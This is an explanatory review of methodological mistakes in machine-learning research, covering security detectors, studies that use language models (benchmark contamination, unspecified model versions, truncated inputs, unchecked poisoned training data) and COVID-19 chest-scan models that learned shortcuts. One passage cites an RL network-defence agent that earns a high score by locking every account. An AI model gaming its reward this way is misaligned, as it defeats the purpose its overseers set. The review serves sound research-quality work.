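VulDeePecker is a neural network that reads short pieces of code and predicts whether they contain a vulnerability. Arp and colleagues retrained it on 39,757 pieces of code, 26% of them vulnerable. The vulnerabilities involved buffers, which are fixed-size areas of memory. An attacker can sometimes take control of a program by making it write more data into a buffer than fits.

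As a baseline, they trained a support vector machine whose features were sequences of up to three symbols, regardless of where in the code the sequences appeared. They also used AutoSklearn, a program that tries many standard models and combines the best.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | Recall at a 2.9% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 81.8% |
| Support vector machine | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |
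| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 0.982 | 89.4% |

The three have practically equal AUCs. But the neural network missed 18% of the vulnerabilities at a false-alarm rate that a programmer might tolerate, while the simple model missed 4%. AUC can hide a difference of this size because it averages over all cut-offs, including those where the detector would flag half of all harmless code. Arp and colleagues recommend calculating AUC only over false-alarm rates acceptable in practice.

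The result also suggests that the network had not learned how a program works, because a model that ignores most of the code's structure did better. To see what it had learned instead, Arp and colleagues estimated how much each symbol contributed to a prediction. They found brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers among the most influential, and concluded that the network relied on accidental patterns in the dataset.

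Their evidence for one such pattern is weaker. Some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code. Of 116 buffers of size 32, 115 were in safe code. But such strongly skewed sizes are rare, and VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders before passing the code to its network, so the network never receives the actual sizes.

That replacement also removes the numbers needed to tell whether the data fit into the buffer. The same problem occurs when VulDeePecker cuts each piece of code to 50 symbols and loses the line that sets the buffer's size. Arp and colleagues count these cases as label inaccuracy, since the label "vulnerable" no longer follows from the code given to the network.

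### Code authorship: the unused template

Researchers have trained models to recognise a program's author from habits of layout and style. They often test these models on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Arp and colleagues used entries from the 2017 contest by 204 programmers, who each solved the same eight problems. Because the problems were the same, a model couldn't identify people by the subject of their code.

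The contest rewards speed, however, so most entrants paste in a personal template of ready-made code, much of which goes unused. A model can identify an author from this unused code. Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes it and tested two leading methods. Both scored well on the original entries. When the researchers deleted the unused code from only the test entries, the accuracy of both methods fell by 48%. When they deleted it from the training entries too, accuracy was only 6% lower than on the original entries for one method and 7% lower for the other.

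The 48% shows how much the original models relied on templates, but it overstates how much templates inflated the published scores, because those models were trained with templates and tested without them. The 6% and 7% are better estimates of that inflation. Even after correcting for it, models can identify authors from their code, at least in this contest.

Whether a template is a spurious feature depends on the purpose. It is a good clue to whether two anonymous contest entries are by the same person, but useless for finding out who wrote a piece of malware. Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers first define the goal and then check that what the model has learned fits it.

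### Network intrusion: counting packets

Kitsune is an intrusion detector made of autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. After training on normal traffic, they reproduce unusual traffic badly, which sets off an alarm. Kitsune calculates 115 features for every packet, feeds them to 12 autoencoders, and passes the results to one more.

Arp and colleagues tested it on a recording that its developers had published. The recording covers 119 minutes on a small wireless network of three computers and nine other devices, such as cameras. Mirai, a program that takes over such devices, starts to spread after 74 minutes.

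Their baseline has a single feature, the number of packets in the last ten seconds. They found the range that held the middle half of the counts in a stretch of normal traffic, then extended it on both sides by one and a half times its width. Any packet that arrives while the count is outside the extended range triggers an alarm. Statisticians have used this rule since the 1970s to mark unusual values on charts.

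| Detector | AUC | Recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Recall with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The packet count performs better because the attack in the recording is obvious. Traffic changes abruptly when the attack begins, and all harmless traffic stops at the same moment, which Arp and colleagues take as a sign that the data was put together incorrectly. In a real network, the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic.

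The experiment shows that results on this recording can't justify a system as complex as Kitsune. This matters more than usual because Kitsune's developers designed it for small devices with little computing power. Trying a simple baseline would have shown them that the test was too easy. The experiment doesn't show that counting packets would catch Mirai in the wild, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks, and Arp and colleagues make neither claim.

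### Repairing wrong labels

In an appendix, Arp and colleagues tested how much damage label errors do and whether they can be repaired automatically. When they swapped 9.7% of the labels in DREBIN's training data at random, the model's precision fell from 90% to 34%. They then used a published program to find and remove suspicious examples. It caught 84% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.2% of the right ones. Precision recovered to 89%, but recall was 86%, down from the original 93%.

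Real label errors are probably harder to find than random ones. If several antivirus programs mislabel a whole family of apps in the same way, the wrong labels will be consistent, and a program that looks for outliers may miss them.

Arp and colleagues chose the four systems from areas in which they had published, and admit that this choice was biased. The experiments therefore show how large the effects of these mistakes can be, but not how large they usually are.

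### What the papers' authors thought

Arp and colleagues wrote to 135 authors of the 30 papers, and 49 authors from 13 of the papers replied. All 49 accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the mistakes, and 48 thought the study would help raise awareness.

Authors who replied agreed with the reviewers' findings 63% of the time on average, and admitted to an average of 2.8 mistakes per paper, while the reviewers found five. Some of that gap may be due to who replied, since authors who thought the review was unfair may have been more or less likely to answer. The authors may also be right in some cases, since they know what they did.

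The authors also rated how common and how avoidable each mistake is. For example, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluations are frequent in security papers, and 77% said the same of the base rate fallacy. Only 62% thought unsuitable measures are easy to avoid, and 46% thought so of the base rate fallacy. (These percentages all fit fractions of 13, so they are probably shares of the 13 papers, not the 49 people.) When asked whether data snooping is easy to avoid, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed, which Arp and colleagues see as evidence that researchers don't share a clear idea of what it is.

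### Thirty papers out of 744

The main objection to the counts is that Arp and colleagues picked the papers by hand. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, searched the same four conferences from 2013 to 2022 for every paper whose authors had trained a model, and found 744. The 30 are about 4% of that number. Even if the 30 had been chosen at random, the 73% for data snooping would have a margin of error of 16 points.

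The choice of papers could bias the result in either direction. The papers had passed strict peer review and many are highly cited, so they may be better than average. But Arp and colleagues also wanted papers that apply machine learning prominently and successfully, and a paper with inflated scores is more likely to look successful.

Even in a better sample, some papers would omit what a reviewer needs to know. Olszewski and colleagues found no code for 60% of the 744 papers, and 56% of the code they found would not run, even after they spent up to an hour per paper trying to get it working. An outsider could therefore run the code of fewer than one paper in five.

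The small sample has also limited later work. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, used the 30 graded papers to teach a small language model to spot the same mistakes. They left out the two most common, sampling bias and data snooping, because their method requires at least five papers without the mistake and there were only three and four, respectively. For biased parameter selection, where most grades were "unclear", the tool did little better than guessing. It was right at least 90% of the time on the other seven mistakes, but the test used only 20 papers, so a single paper changed the accuracy by five percentage points. Only seven of the 30 papers had spurious correlations, so the test can have included very few of them. Heye and colleagues want to repeat the work on a larger and more representative set.

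McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) selected papers more systematically for *SoK*, a study of reinforcement learning in security. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, usually in a simulation. The team ran keyword searches that returned 1,603 papers, kept those from well-ranked venues or with more than ten citations a year, and narrowed these to the 66 that fitted the topic. Two reviewers graded each paper for 11 mistakes, most of them specific to reinforcement learning. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8.

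One of the 11 is a simulation that doesn't match the real task, which McFadden and colleagues found fully present in 17 papers and partly present in six. They give the example of an agent that defends a network and earns a high score by locking every account, which would be useless in practice.

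## Security research with language models: nine mistakes in 72 papers

Arp and colleagues compiled their list of ten mistakes before language models became common in security research. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet. Researchers give it a task by writing an instruction, called a prompt. They use these models for work such as finding and repairing vulnerable code, and they also study how to attack and protect the models themselves.

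In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar study of newer security research that uses language models. Their team of 15 includes Arp and Quiring from the earlier study. They defined nine mistakes, counted them in 72 papers, and ran experiments to see how much some of the mistakes can change a result.

### Choosing and grading the papers

The 72 papers appeared in 2023 and 2024 at the four security conferences that Arp and colleagues used and at four leading software engineering conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found more than 1,000 candidates, and Evertz and colleagues kept every security paper whose main contribution depended on a language model. The counts therefore cover nearly everything these conferences published on the subject in those two years, but not less selective venues or later research.

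Two reviewers graded each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. Only 25 of the 648 grades went to a larger group. The grading scale resembles Arp's and adds "likely present" for mistakes that are probable but that nobody can prove.

Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale much like the one in Arp's study. Agreement was lowest for generalising from one model to others (0.27) and for leakage (0.28), so those counts depend most on the reviewers' judgement. Evertz and colleagues don't say which paper made which mistake, so outsiders can't check the grades.

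| Mistake | Present | Partly present | Likely present | Discussed by the paper's authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version not identified | 53 | 9 | – | 0 |
| Data leakage | 15 | 5 | 27 | 10 |
| Generalising from one model to others | 14 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| Input cut off | 14 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Prompt wording not varied or adapted | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spurious correlations | 4 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| No protection against poisoned data | 3 | – | 17 | 0 |
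| Unchecked labels from a language model | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Training on text from a language model | 10 | – | – | 0 |

A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure. Some of the paper's percentages don't match its counts. It reports leakage in 65.2% of papers in one place and 57% in another, and it gives eight papers with unchecked labels as 15.3% of the 72, but 15.3% would be 11 papers. The counts are consistent with each other, and the 47 papers with leakage are 65% of 72.

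As in Arp's study, every paper had at least one mistake fully or partly present. Missing model versions affected 62 of the 72 papers. Authors discussed 15.7% of the mistakes in their papers, compared with 22% in Arp's study.

Leakage, spurious correlations, label errors and poisoned data are old problems that take a new form with language models. The other five mistakes rarely arose before these models.

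### Leakage from secret training data

The loan group could keep its test set out of training because it trained the model itself. Researchers who use a language model usually start with one that a company has already trained on internet text, which may have included the test set, a problem called contamination. Companies rarely publish their training data. OpenAI described GPT-4's only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources".

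The reviewers therefore relied on each model's cut-off date, after which no text went into its training. If a test set was on the internet before that date, they usually graded leakage as "likely present". This grade accounts for 27 of the 47 papers counted as having leakage. The other 20 (28% of the 72 papers) were graded "present", but leakage is not proven in all of them, because the instructions allowed that grade where researchers widely assume that a source, such as Wikipedia, was in the training data.

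Evertz and colleagues then tested whether such suspicions are justified for PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerable code from well-known projects. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first half of each of 100 notes that programmers had attached to their code changes, and asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 functions. No model reproduced the missing half of any note or function, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match.

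The test can't rule out contamination, because a model may have trained on a text it can't recite. One way to be sure is to search the training data, which the developers of the open model StarCoder allow. *VulKey* (2026), a study of automatic code repair, searched StarCoder's data and found 13 of 435 PrimeVul test samples there. The repair method succeeded on only two of the 13, so they can't have raised its score much.

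In a separate experiment, Evertz and colleagues trained CodeT5+, a small language model for code, to detect vulnerabilities in PrimeVul and two similar datasets. They deliberately included some of the test data in the training data. F1 rose almost in proportion to the share of test data they leaked, and was 0.08 to 0.11 higher when they leaked 20%.

But these test cases came with their labels, and the model trained on them ten times. A company's model is more likely to have trained on the code from the web, without the label "vulnerable". The experiment shows what happens when test data get into the training for a specific task, but it is weaker evidence about the kind of contamination the reviewers suspected in the 27 papers.

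### Does contamination raise scores?

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, points out that finding a test question in the training data doesn't show how much it changed the score. To measure that, Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to the right one, so a model that hasn't seen the answers can only guess and will be right 25% of the time. Singh then trained one copy of each model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, and compared the two copies' scores on each task.

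Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed their structure. Rewording a public benchmark is therefore not enough to remove contamination. The size of the effect is specific to this experiment, in which each answer appeared 64 times in training and the best model still got only 36% of the tasks right.

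For real benchmarks, researchers can compare scores on material from before and after a model's cut-off date. The results so far conflict. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) contains vulnerable Java code with publication dates. For Claude Sonnet 4, 59% of the test cases were older than the cut-off and so could have been in its training data. If memory had helped, scores should have been lower on the newer cases. Three of the four strongest models did slightly better on them, and only DeepSeek-v3 did worse, with an F1 of 0.286 against 0.302 on all cases. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four improved, but their table shows otherwise. The scores come from a sample of only 200 cases, so chance could explain the differences.

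Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, also found no benefit from contamination. They trained three models on public datasets that included some of the Linux vulnerabilities in their test, and the models did no better on those than on the rest. The researchers checked the overlap function by function and found that 84% of the supposedly contaminated samples contained nothing useful to memorise, often because the vulnerable function itself was missing. However, no model in the study scored above 52.1% overall on a task where guessing gets 50%, so the result can't show how contamination affects a model that can do the task.

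*CVE-Factory* (2026) found evidence to the contrary when it had ten models repair 190 recently published vulnerabilities. Nearly all the models did worse on vulnerabilities published after the model's release. The logs suggest that the models knew the older code better but had not memorised the repairs. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps on older vulnerabilities and 10.3 on newer ones. Whether this counts as leakage depends on what a paper claims. Familiarity with popular open-source programs is a real advantage for a tool meant to repair them, but it won't help with a company's private code.

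The clearest case of contamination is in general programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and developers long used it to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 rounds. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not given them away. The post doesn't give the number of affected tasks, but OpenAI has stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark.

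*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination. When its developers removed the cases they judged to be contaminated, the ten best results fell by up to 11.8% of their value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark. The drop was larger for harder tasks, perhaps because models rely more on memory when they can't work out a solution. Part of the drop could also come from removing tasks that were easier for other reasons.

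A new benchmark stays useful only for a while. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, and that solutions have already leaked for SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommends in its place.

### Testing for contamination and reporting it

Some researchers try to detect memorisation from a model's answers. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts describe a problem to the model one piece at a time, without showing the code, and check whether its replies contain details they have not yet revealed. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes asking the same question in separate sessions, assuming that a memorised solution will be the same every time while a reasoned one will vary. This assumption is weakest for short repairs, which may have only one sensible answer.

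Testing on data from after the model's cut-off avoids having to interpret the answers. *Trident* (2026), which uses a language model to write rules for detecting malware, initially relied on a dataset several years older than the model's cut-off. It repeated the test with nearly 5,000 malicious programs first seen in 2026, a year after the cut-off, and got similar results.

Testing on recent vulnerabilities prevents leakage only if researchers know the models' training cut-off dates. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used recent vulnerabilities but could not establish the exact dates. It argued that there was no sign of leakage because every model missed one vulnerability that was already public. But the models could have missed that one and still recalled others from their training data.

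Keeping a test set secret is also less protection than it seems. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination, and a secret test set prevents only the first:

- The test question itself was in the training data.
- The document on which somebody based the question was in the training data.
- The question asks for a prediction, but the outcome was known before the model's cut-off.
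- The question is new, but so many like it were in the training data that the model can follow a pattern.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

Two people who had not designed the study graded 38 reports of model evaluations, including company reports and research papers. Only 5% of the reports fully described their precautions against the first kind, and none covered all five. The percentages are rough because, as in Evertz's study, the graders often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a version of kappa.

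### Labels, shortcuts and poisoned data

Label errors used to come mainly from people or antivirus programs. In 15 of the 72 papers, researchers had a language model assign labels and did not, or probably did not, check enough of them. Some used the model to judge whether an attack on another model had succeeded. Researchers are more aware of this mistake than of any other on the list, and discussed it in nine of the 15 papers.

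*CVE-Factory*, which uses language models to turn published vulnerabilities into test tasks, shows why checking matters. The system reported 499 successes, but 187 of them failed when people checked. The researchers then had a language model judge the tasks. It wrongly passed or flagged 16 of 70 cases, mostly because it accepted excuses that other models had written earlier in the process. After the researchers rewrote its instructions, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on all 500 cases. They only knew that these labels were good because people had labelled the same cases.

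Evertz and colleagues recommend that several people check a sample of the labels large enough to estimate the error rate, and that researchers report how often the checkers agreed. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a study of similar problems in software engineering, adds that it may matter little which model produced the labels if researchers check them against a reliable reference.

Spurious correlations are hard to prove because researchers can't easily tell what a language model relies on. The reviewers graded this mistake "likely present" in 17 of the 22 papers where they identified it. They looked for signs such as results that varied greatly between models, or a much simpler feature that would work as well. An earlier study cited by Evertz and colleagues found that vulnerability detectors with top benchmark scores could not tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version.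 Zibaeirad and Vieira built their test from such pairs, which may be why the models they tested did little better than guessing.

Attackers can post misleading code or text on public sites in the hope that it ends up in a model's training data. The reviewers marked a paper for poisoned data if its researchers trained a model on material from such sites without checking it, even if nobody had found poison. They marked three papers, and another 17 as likely.

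### Which model, exactly?

The most common mistake, failing to specify the model precisely, is also the easiest to avoid. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, which companies replace from time to time. Evertz and colleagues expect a paper to give the exact version and to say whether the researchers used a company's website or its programming interface. If the researchers ran the model themselves, the paper should also state the quantisation, which is how coarsely the model's numbers were rounded to save memory. Omitting any one of these details was enough for the mistake to be graded "present", so some of the 53 papers may have come close to meeting the standard.

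The team rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful posts on X to show how the model version can affect results. The method's developers had said only that they used GPT-4. The model answers a series of questions about each post and then decides whether it is hateful.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
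| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

These scores are consistent with a test set of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful. If so, the three versions caught 128, 64 and 96 of the hateful posts, and chance is very unlikely to explain such gaps. The newer versions seem to apply a narrower definition of hate. For example, the oldest version classified a crude insult to an unvaccinated person as hate, while GPT-4.1 classified it as toxic but not hateful because it did not incite violence or hatred.

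The versions differ more than the comparison suggests. The middle row is a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI sells GPT-4.1 as a separate model. Evertz and colleagues also note that a different prompt would probably have narrowed the gaps. The experiment shows how much results can differ between models that share a vague name, but a careful reader who saw only "GPT-4" would not have chosen GPT-4.1.

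Even when a paper gives the exact model version, others may be unable to repeat the work because companies withdraw old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in its own study were no longer available on 17 August 2026. Google withdrew the model behind *Trident* while the system's developers were still running their experiments. But if a paper names the version, readers at least know which model the result describes.

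### Cut-off inputs

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. If the input is longer, the software running the model drops the rest. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or fewer.

About half of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets are longer than 512 tokens (42% in Devign, 52% in DiverseVul and 65% in PrimeVul). Evertz and colleagues give the average as 49.3% in the text and 52.8% in a table. In one function from the PostgreSQL database, the calculation that causes the vulnerability starts at token 692. A model with a limit of 512 tokens never receives that line, yet the function is still labeled vulnerable. VulDeePecker had the same problem with the code it cut to 50 symbols.

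Few functions would be too long for the newer models that Zibaeirad and Vieira tested, which accept between 16,000 and a million tokens. Only 31% of their older Linux samples would have fitted into 512 tokens. The models still did hardly better than guessing, so input limits are only part of what makes the task difficult.

### Prompts, substitutes and second-hand text

In 23 of the 72 papers, researchers used, or probably used, one prompt for every model or a prompt too vague for the task. A low score may then reflect the prompt rather than the model. Evertz and colleagues did not test the effect of this mistake because others had already studied it. *CVE-Factory* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks in one program that let it work on code and 28% in another. The paper attributes the gap to the programs' built-in instructions, because the model tended to stop too early when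 it was not told to test its repairs. The programs also differ in other ways, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

In ten papers, researchers trained a model on text from another language model. To test the danger, Evertz and colleagues trained a small code model on its own output ten times in a row. With each round, the new output became harder for the original model to predict, a sign that the code was drifting away from what people write. This is an extreme case, and researchers who train only once, on a mix of generated and real data, may not see a similar effect.

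The remaining mistake is to test some models and make claims about others, or about language models in general. It occurred in 34 papers, 19 of which were graded as partial cases because their claims were vague. Models can differ a lot even when their scores are similar. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's test, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 96% of the vulnerable samples and nearly all the repaired ones vulnerable, while GPT-4.1-mini labelled almost everything safe. Both were right about half the time, and a researcher who had tested only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), code from successive DeepSeek and Moonshot models changed in opposite directions on the same type of vulnerability.

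The same caution applies to Evertz's own experiments. The newest models tested date from April 2025, and companies have since replaced them. Only tests of later models would show whether they handle hateful posts differently or recite more of PrimeVul.

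## COVID-19 chest scans: 62 papers and no usable model

It is hard to prove that a language model relies on a spurious correlation, but easier with a model that reads chest scans, because researchers can change one detail of a scan and check whether the prediction changes. Researchers who did this with COVID-19 diagnosis models found that the predictions depended partly on details unrelated to the disease.

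COVID-19 can cause pneumonia, which often shows on a chest X-ray or a CT scan (a set of cross-sectional X-ray images). In 2020, some countries did not have enough RT-PCR tests, which detect the virus in a swab, and researchers hoped models could help diagnose patients from scans. They wrote hundreds of papers within months. Reported accuracies for the best neural networks on X-rays ranged from 88% to 99%.

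In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed the papers that had appeared by 3 October 2020 on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest scans. They concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use. The 2021 journal version covers 62 papers, but the counts below are from the preprint, which covers 61.

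### Screening 2,212 papers

The search returned 2,212 papers. The reviewers judged 415 of them relevant from the titles and abstracts and kept 319 after reading the full texts.

Two reviewers then checked whether each paper described its method well enough for others to repeat it. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had to meet eight requirements from a medical imaging checklist. Papers on other methods needed at least 6 of 36 points on a quality score. Sixty-one papers passed and 258 failed.

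Of the 215 deep-learning papers that failed, 132 did not properly explain how the researchers chose the final model, 125 how they prepared the images, and 105 how they trained the model. Many would have passed if they had stated how the researchers resized, cropped and adjusted the images.

Failing the screening doesn't mean that a model was bad. The reviewers judged each paper by its text alone, even if the missing details were in code posted online, and they excluded papers from leading journals such as *Radiology* and *Cell* on this basis. Their conclusion that no model was usable therefore comes from a close reading of 61 papers. The reviewers established only that the other 258 left out something essential.

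### Risk of bias in the remaining 61

The reviewers graded these papers with PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI. PROBAST divides a study into four parts, and reviewers judge for each part whether the researchers' methods could have distorted the result.

| Part of the study | What could go wrong | High risk | Unclear | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | The patients differ from those the model is for | 45 | 10 | 6 |
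| Predictors | Somebody who knew the diagnosis measured the features | 4 | 38 | 19 |
| Outcome | The labels are unreliable | 11 | 26 | 24 |
| Analysis | There are too few patients, or the test is weak | – | – | 10 |

The other 51 papers had a high or unclear risk in the analysis.

The most common problem was the selection of patients. Anybody could upload images to many of the public collections, so researchers who used them could not be sure that the patients had COVID-19. Images from journal articles also probably show unusual or severe cases more often than typical hospital scans do.

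Some labels were unreliable because doctors had assigned them by looking at the same scans that the model later received. RT-PCR results are better labels, but a study that uses them can't show that a model is better than the RT-PCR test, because every disagreement between the two counts as the model's error.

The reviewers treated fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as a warning sign and more than 2,000 as enough. They admit that this is only a rule of thumb, because neural networks sometimes work well after training on little data. Another frequent fault was testing the model on a single set of patients held back from the same source as the training data.

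Fifty-four papers had a high risk in at least one part, and the remaining seven had an unclear risk in at least one. The reviewers graded the predictors "unclear" in 38 deep-learning papers simply because a neural network works out its own features, so none of those papers could have been free of doubt. The 54 papers with a high risk are therefore stronger evidence than the fact that every paper had some doubt.

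Other reviewers who used PROBAST were just as critical. In the *BMJ*, Wynants and colleagues reviewed COVID-19 prediction models based on any kind of clinical data, and updated the review as new papers appeared. *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* cites a review, probably an early version of theirs, in which 50 of 51 studies had a high risk of bias in the analysis, mainly because their samples were small.

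PROBAST doesn't measure how far a model's score would fall in practice. Researchers usually measure this through external validation, which means testing the model on data from a different source, such as another hospital. They did only internal validation in 47 of the 61 papers, testing on data from the same source as the training data. They reported an external test in 13, but one of these was invalid because the "external" dataset contained both training datasets.

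### How a mixed dataset misleads a model

Early in the pandemic, few scans of COVID-19 patients were public, so many teams took those scans from one collection and scans of other patients from another. Any difference between the two collections, such as the make of scanner, the image compression or the patients' ages, then predicts the label.

During training, a neural network adjusts itself to reduce its errors, and nothing in that process favours signs of disease over other differences. If the source of a scan is easier to recognise than pneumonia, the network will tend to learn the source. A random split of the mixed data puts scans from both sources in the test set, so the shortcut also works there and the score is high. At a new hospital, however, patients with and without COVID-19 come through the same scanner, so the shortcut is useless. The Android malware detector that partly learned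 to tell app stores apart had the same problem.

In 16 of the 61 papers, the researchers compared COVID-19 patients with a public collection of pneumonia scans from children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. The papers commonly failed to mention the children's ages.

The angle of an X-ray can also be a shortcut. Technicians usually X-ray standing patients from behind and patients too ill to stand from the front, so a model can learn to treat the angle as a sign of severe disease.

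Combining image collections also creates duplicates. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from others and published under a new name. The creators of one such dataset combined several sources without realising that one already contained another. A team that trains on one collection and tests on another may therefore be testing on its training images.

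Two experiments on X-rays with the lungs removed show how much models can learn from differences between image sources. According to Roberts and colleagues, Maguolo and Nanni could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes a similar study by Sadre and colleagues, in which models trained on X-rays without the lungs were about as accurate as models trained on the lungs alone.

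In their list of leakage in 30 fields, Kapoor and Narayanan count 16 of the 62 papers in this review as affected. Those are probably the papers that used the children's scans, although the list also mentions duplicates and missing test sets. In their 2022 preprint, they counted all 62 as affected, so the correction lowered their total by 46. But 16 is probably too low, since they count sampling bias as leakage and 45 papers had a high risk of bias in patient selection. The 26% for this field is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

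### An earlier warning from pneumonia

Researchers knew about this problem before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

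Even the 0.931 was misleading. On the Mount Sinai X-rays alone the network's AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH ones it was 0.733. The combined score was higher than both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861.

The rule scores so well because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without it, the rule orders 73% of the pairs correctly and ties on another 25%, where both X-rays come from the same hospital. Ties count half, so the AUC is about 0.86.

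To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital. A network trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians put next to the patient to mark left or right, which looks different in each hospital. But the network didn't need the token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

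They then tested the effect of the difference in pneumonia rates directly. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
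| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the original hospitals, but it did no better on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores seem to fall as the imbalance grows, though that is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

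Using data from one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network predicted with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%), so the scanner was again a clue to the diagnosis.

Some of the difference between the hospitals may also come from the labels, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. External scores were significantly worse in only three of the five comparisons. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the study as an example of subtle sampling bias.

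### Shortcuts in the COVID-19 models

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether the COVID-19 models had the same weakness. They trained their own networks as the published papers described, because most researchers had released instructions but not their trained models. They used two datasets.

| Dataset | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
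|---|---|---|
| First | 408, mostly from journal figures and websites | 112,120 from the NIH |
| Second | 1,596 from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia |

DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on two datasets of chest X-rays. The first is like the data behind many published models. They expected the second to contain fewer shortcuts because its X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from one region and one research team. They tested each network on new X-rays from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. The large drop for both training sets shows that using similar sources in the second dataset had not solved the problem.

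The researchers checked two innocent explanations for the drop, and neither seemed to account for it. One was that complex networks are especially prone to learn shortcuts, but simpler models lost as much performance. The other was that COVID-19 looked different in the two datasets, because journals tend to print clear cases. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

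To find the shortcuts, researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters for left and right, arrows added to an image for publication, and the image corners.

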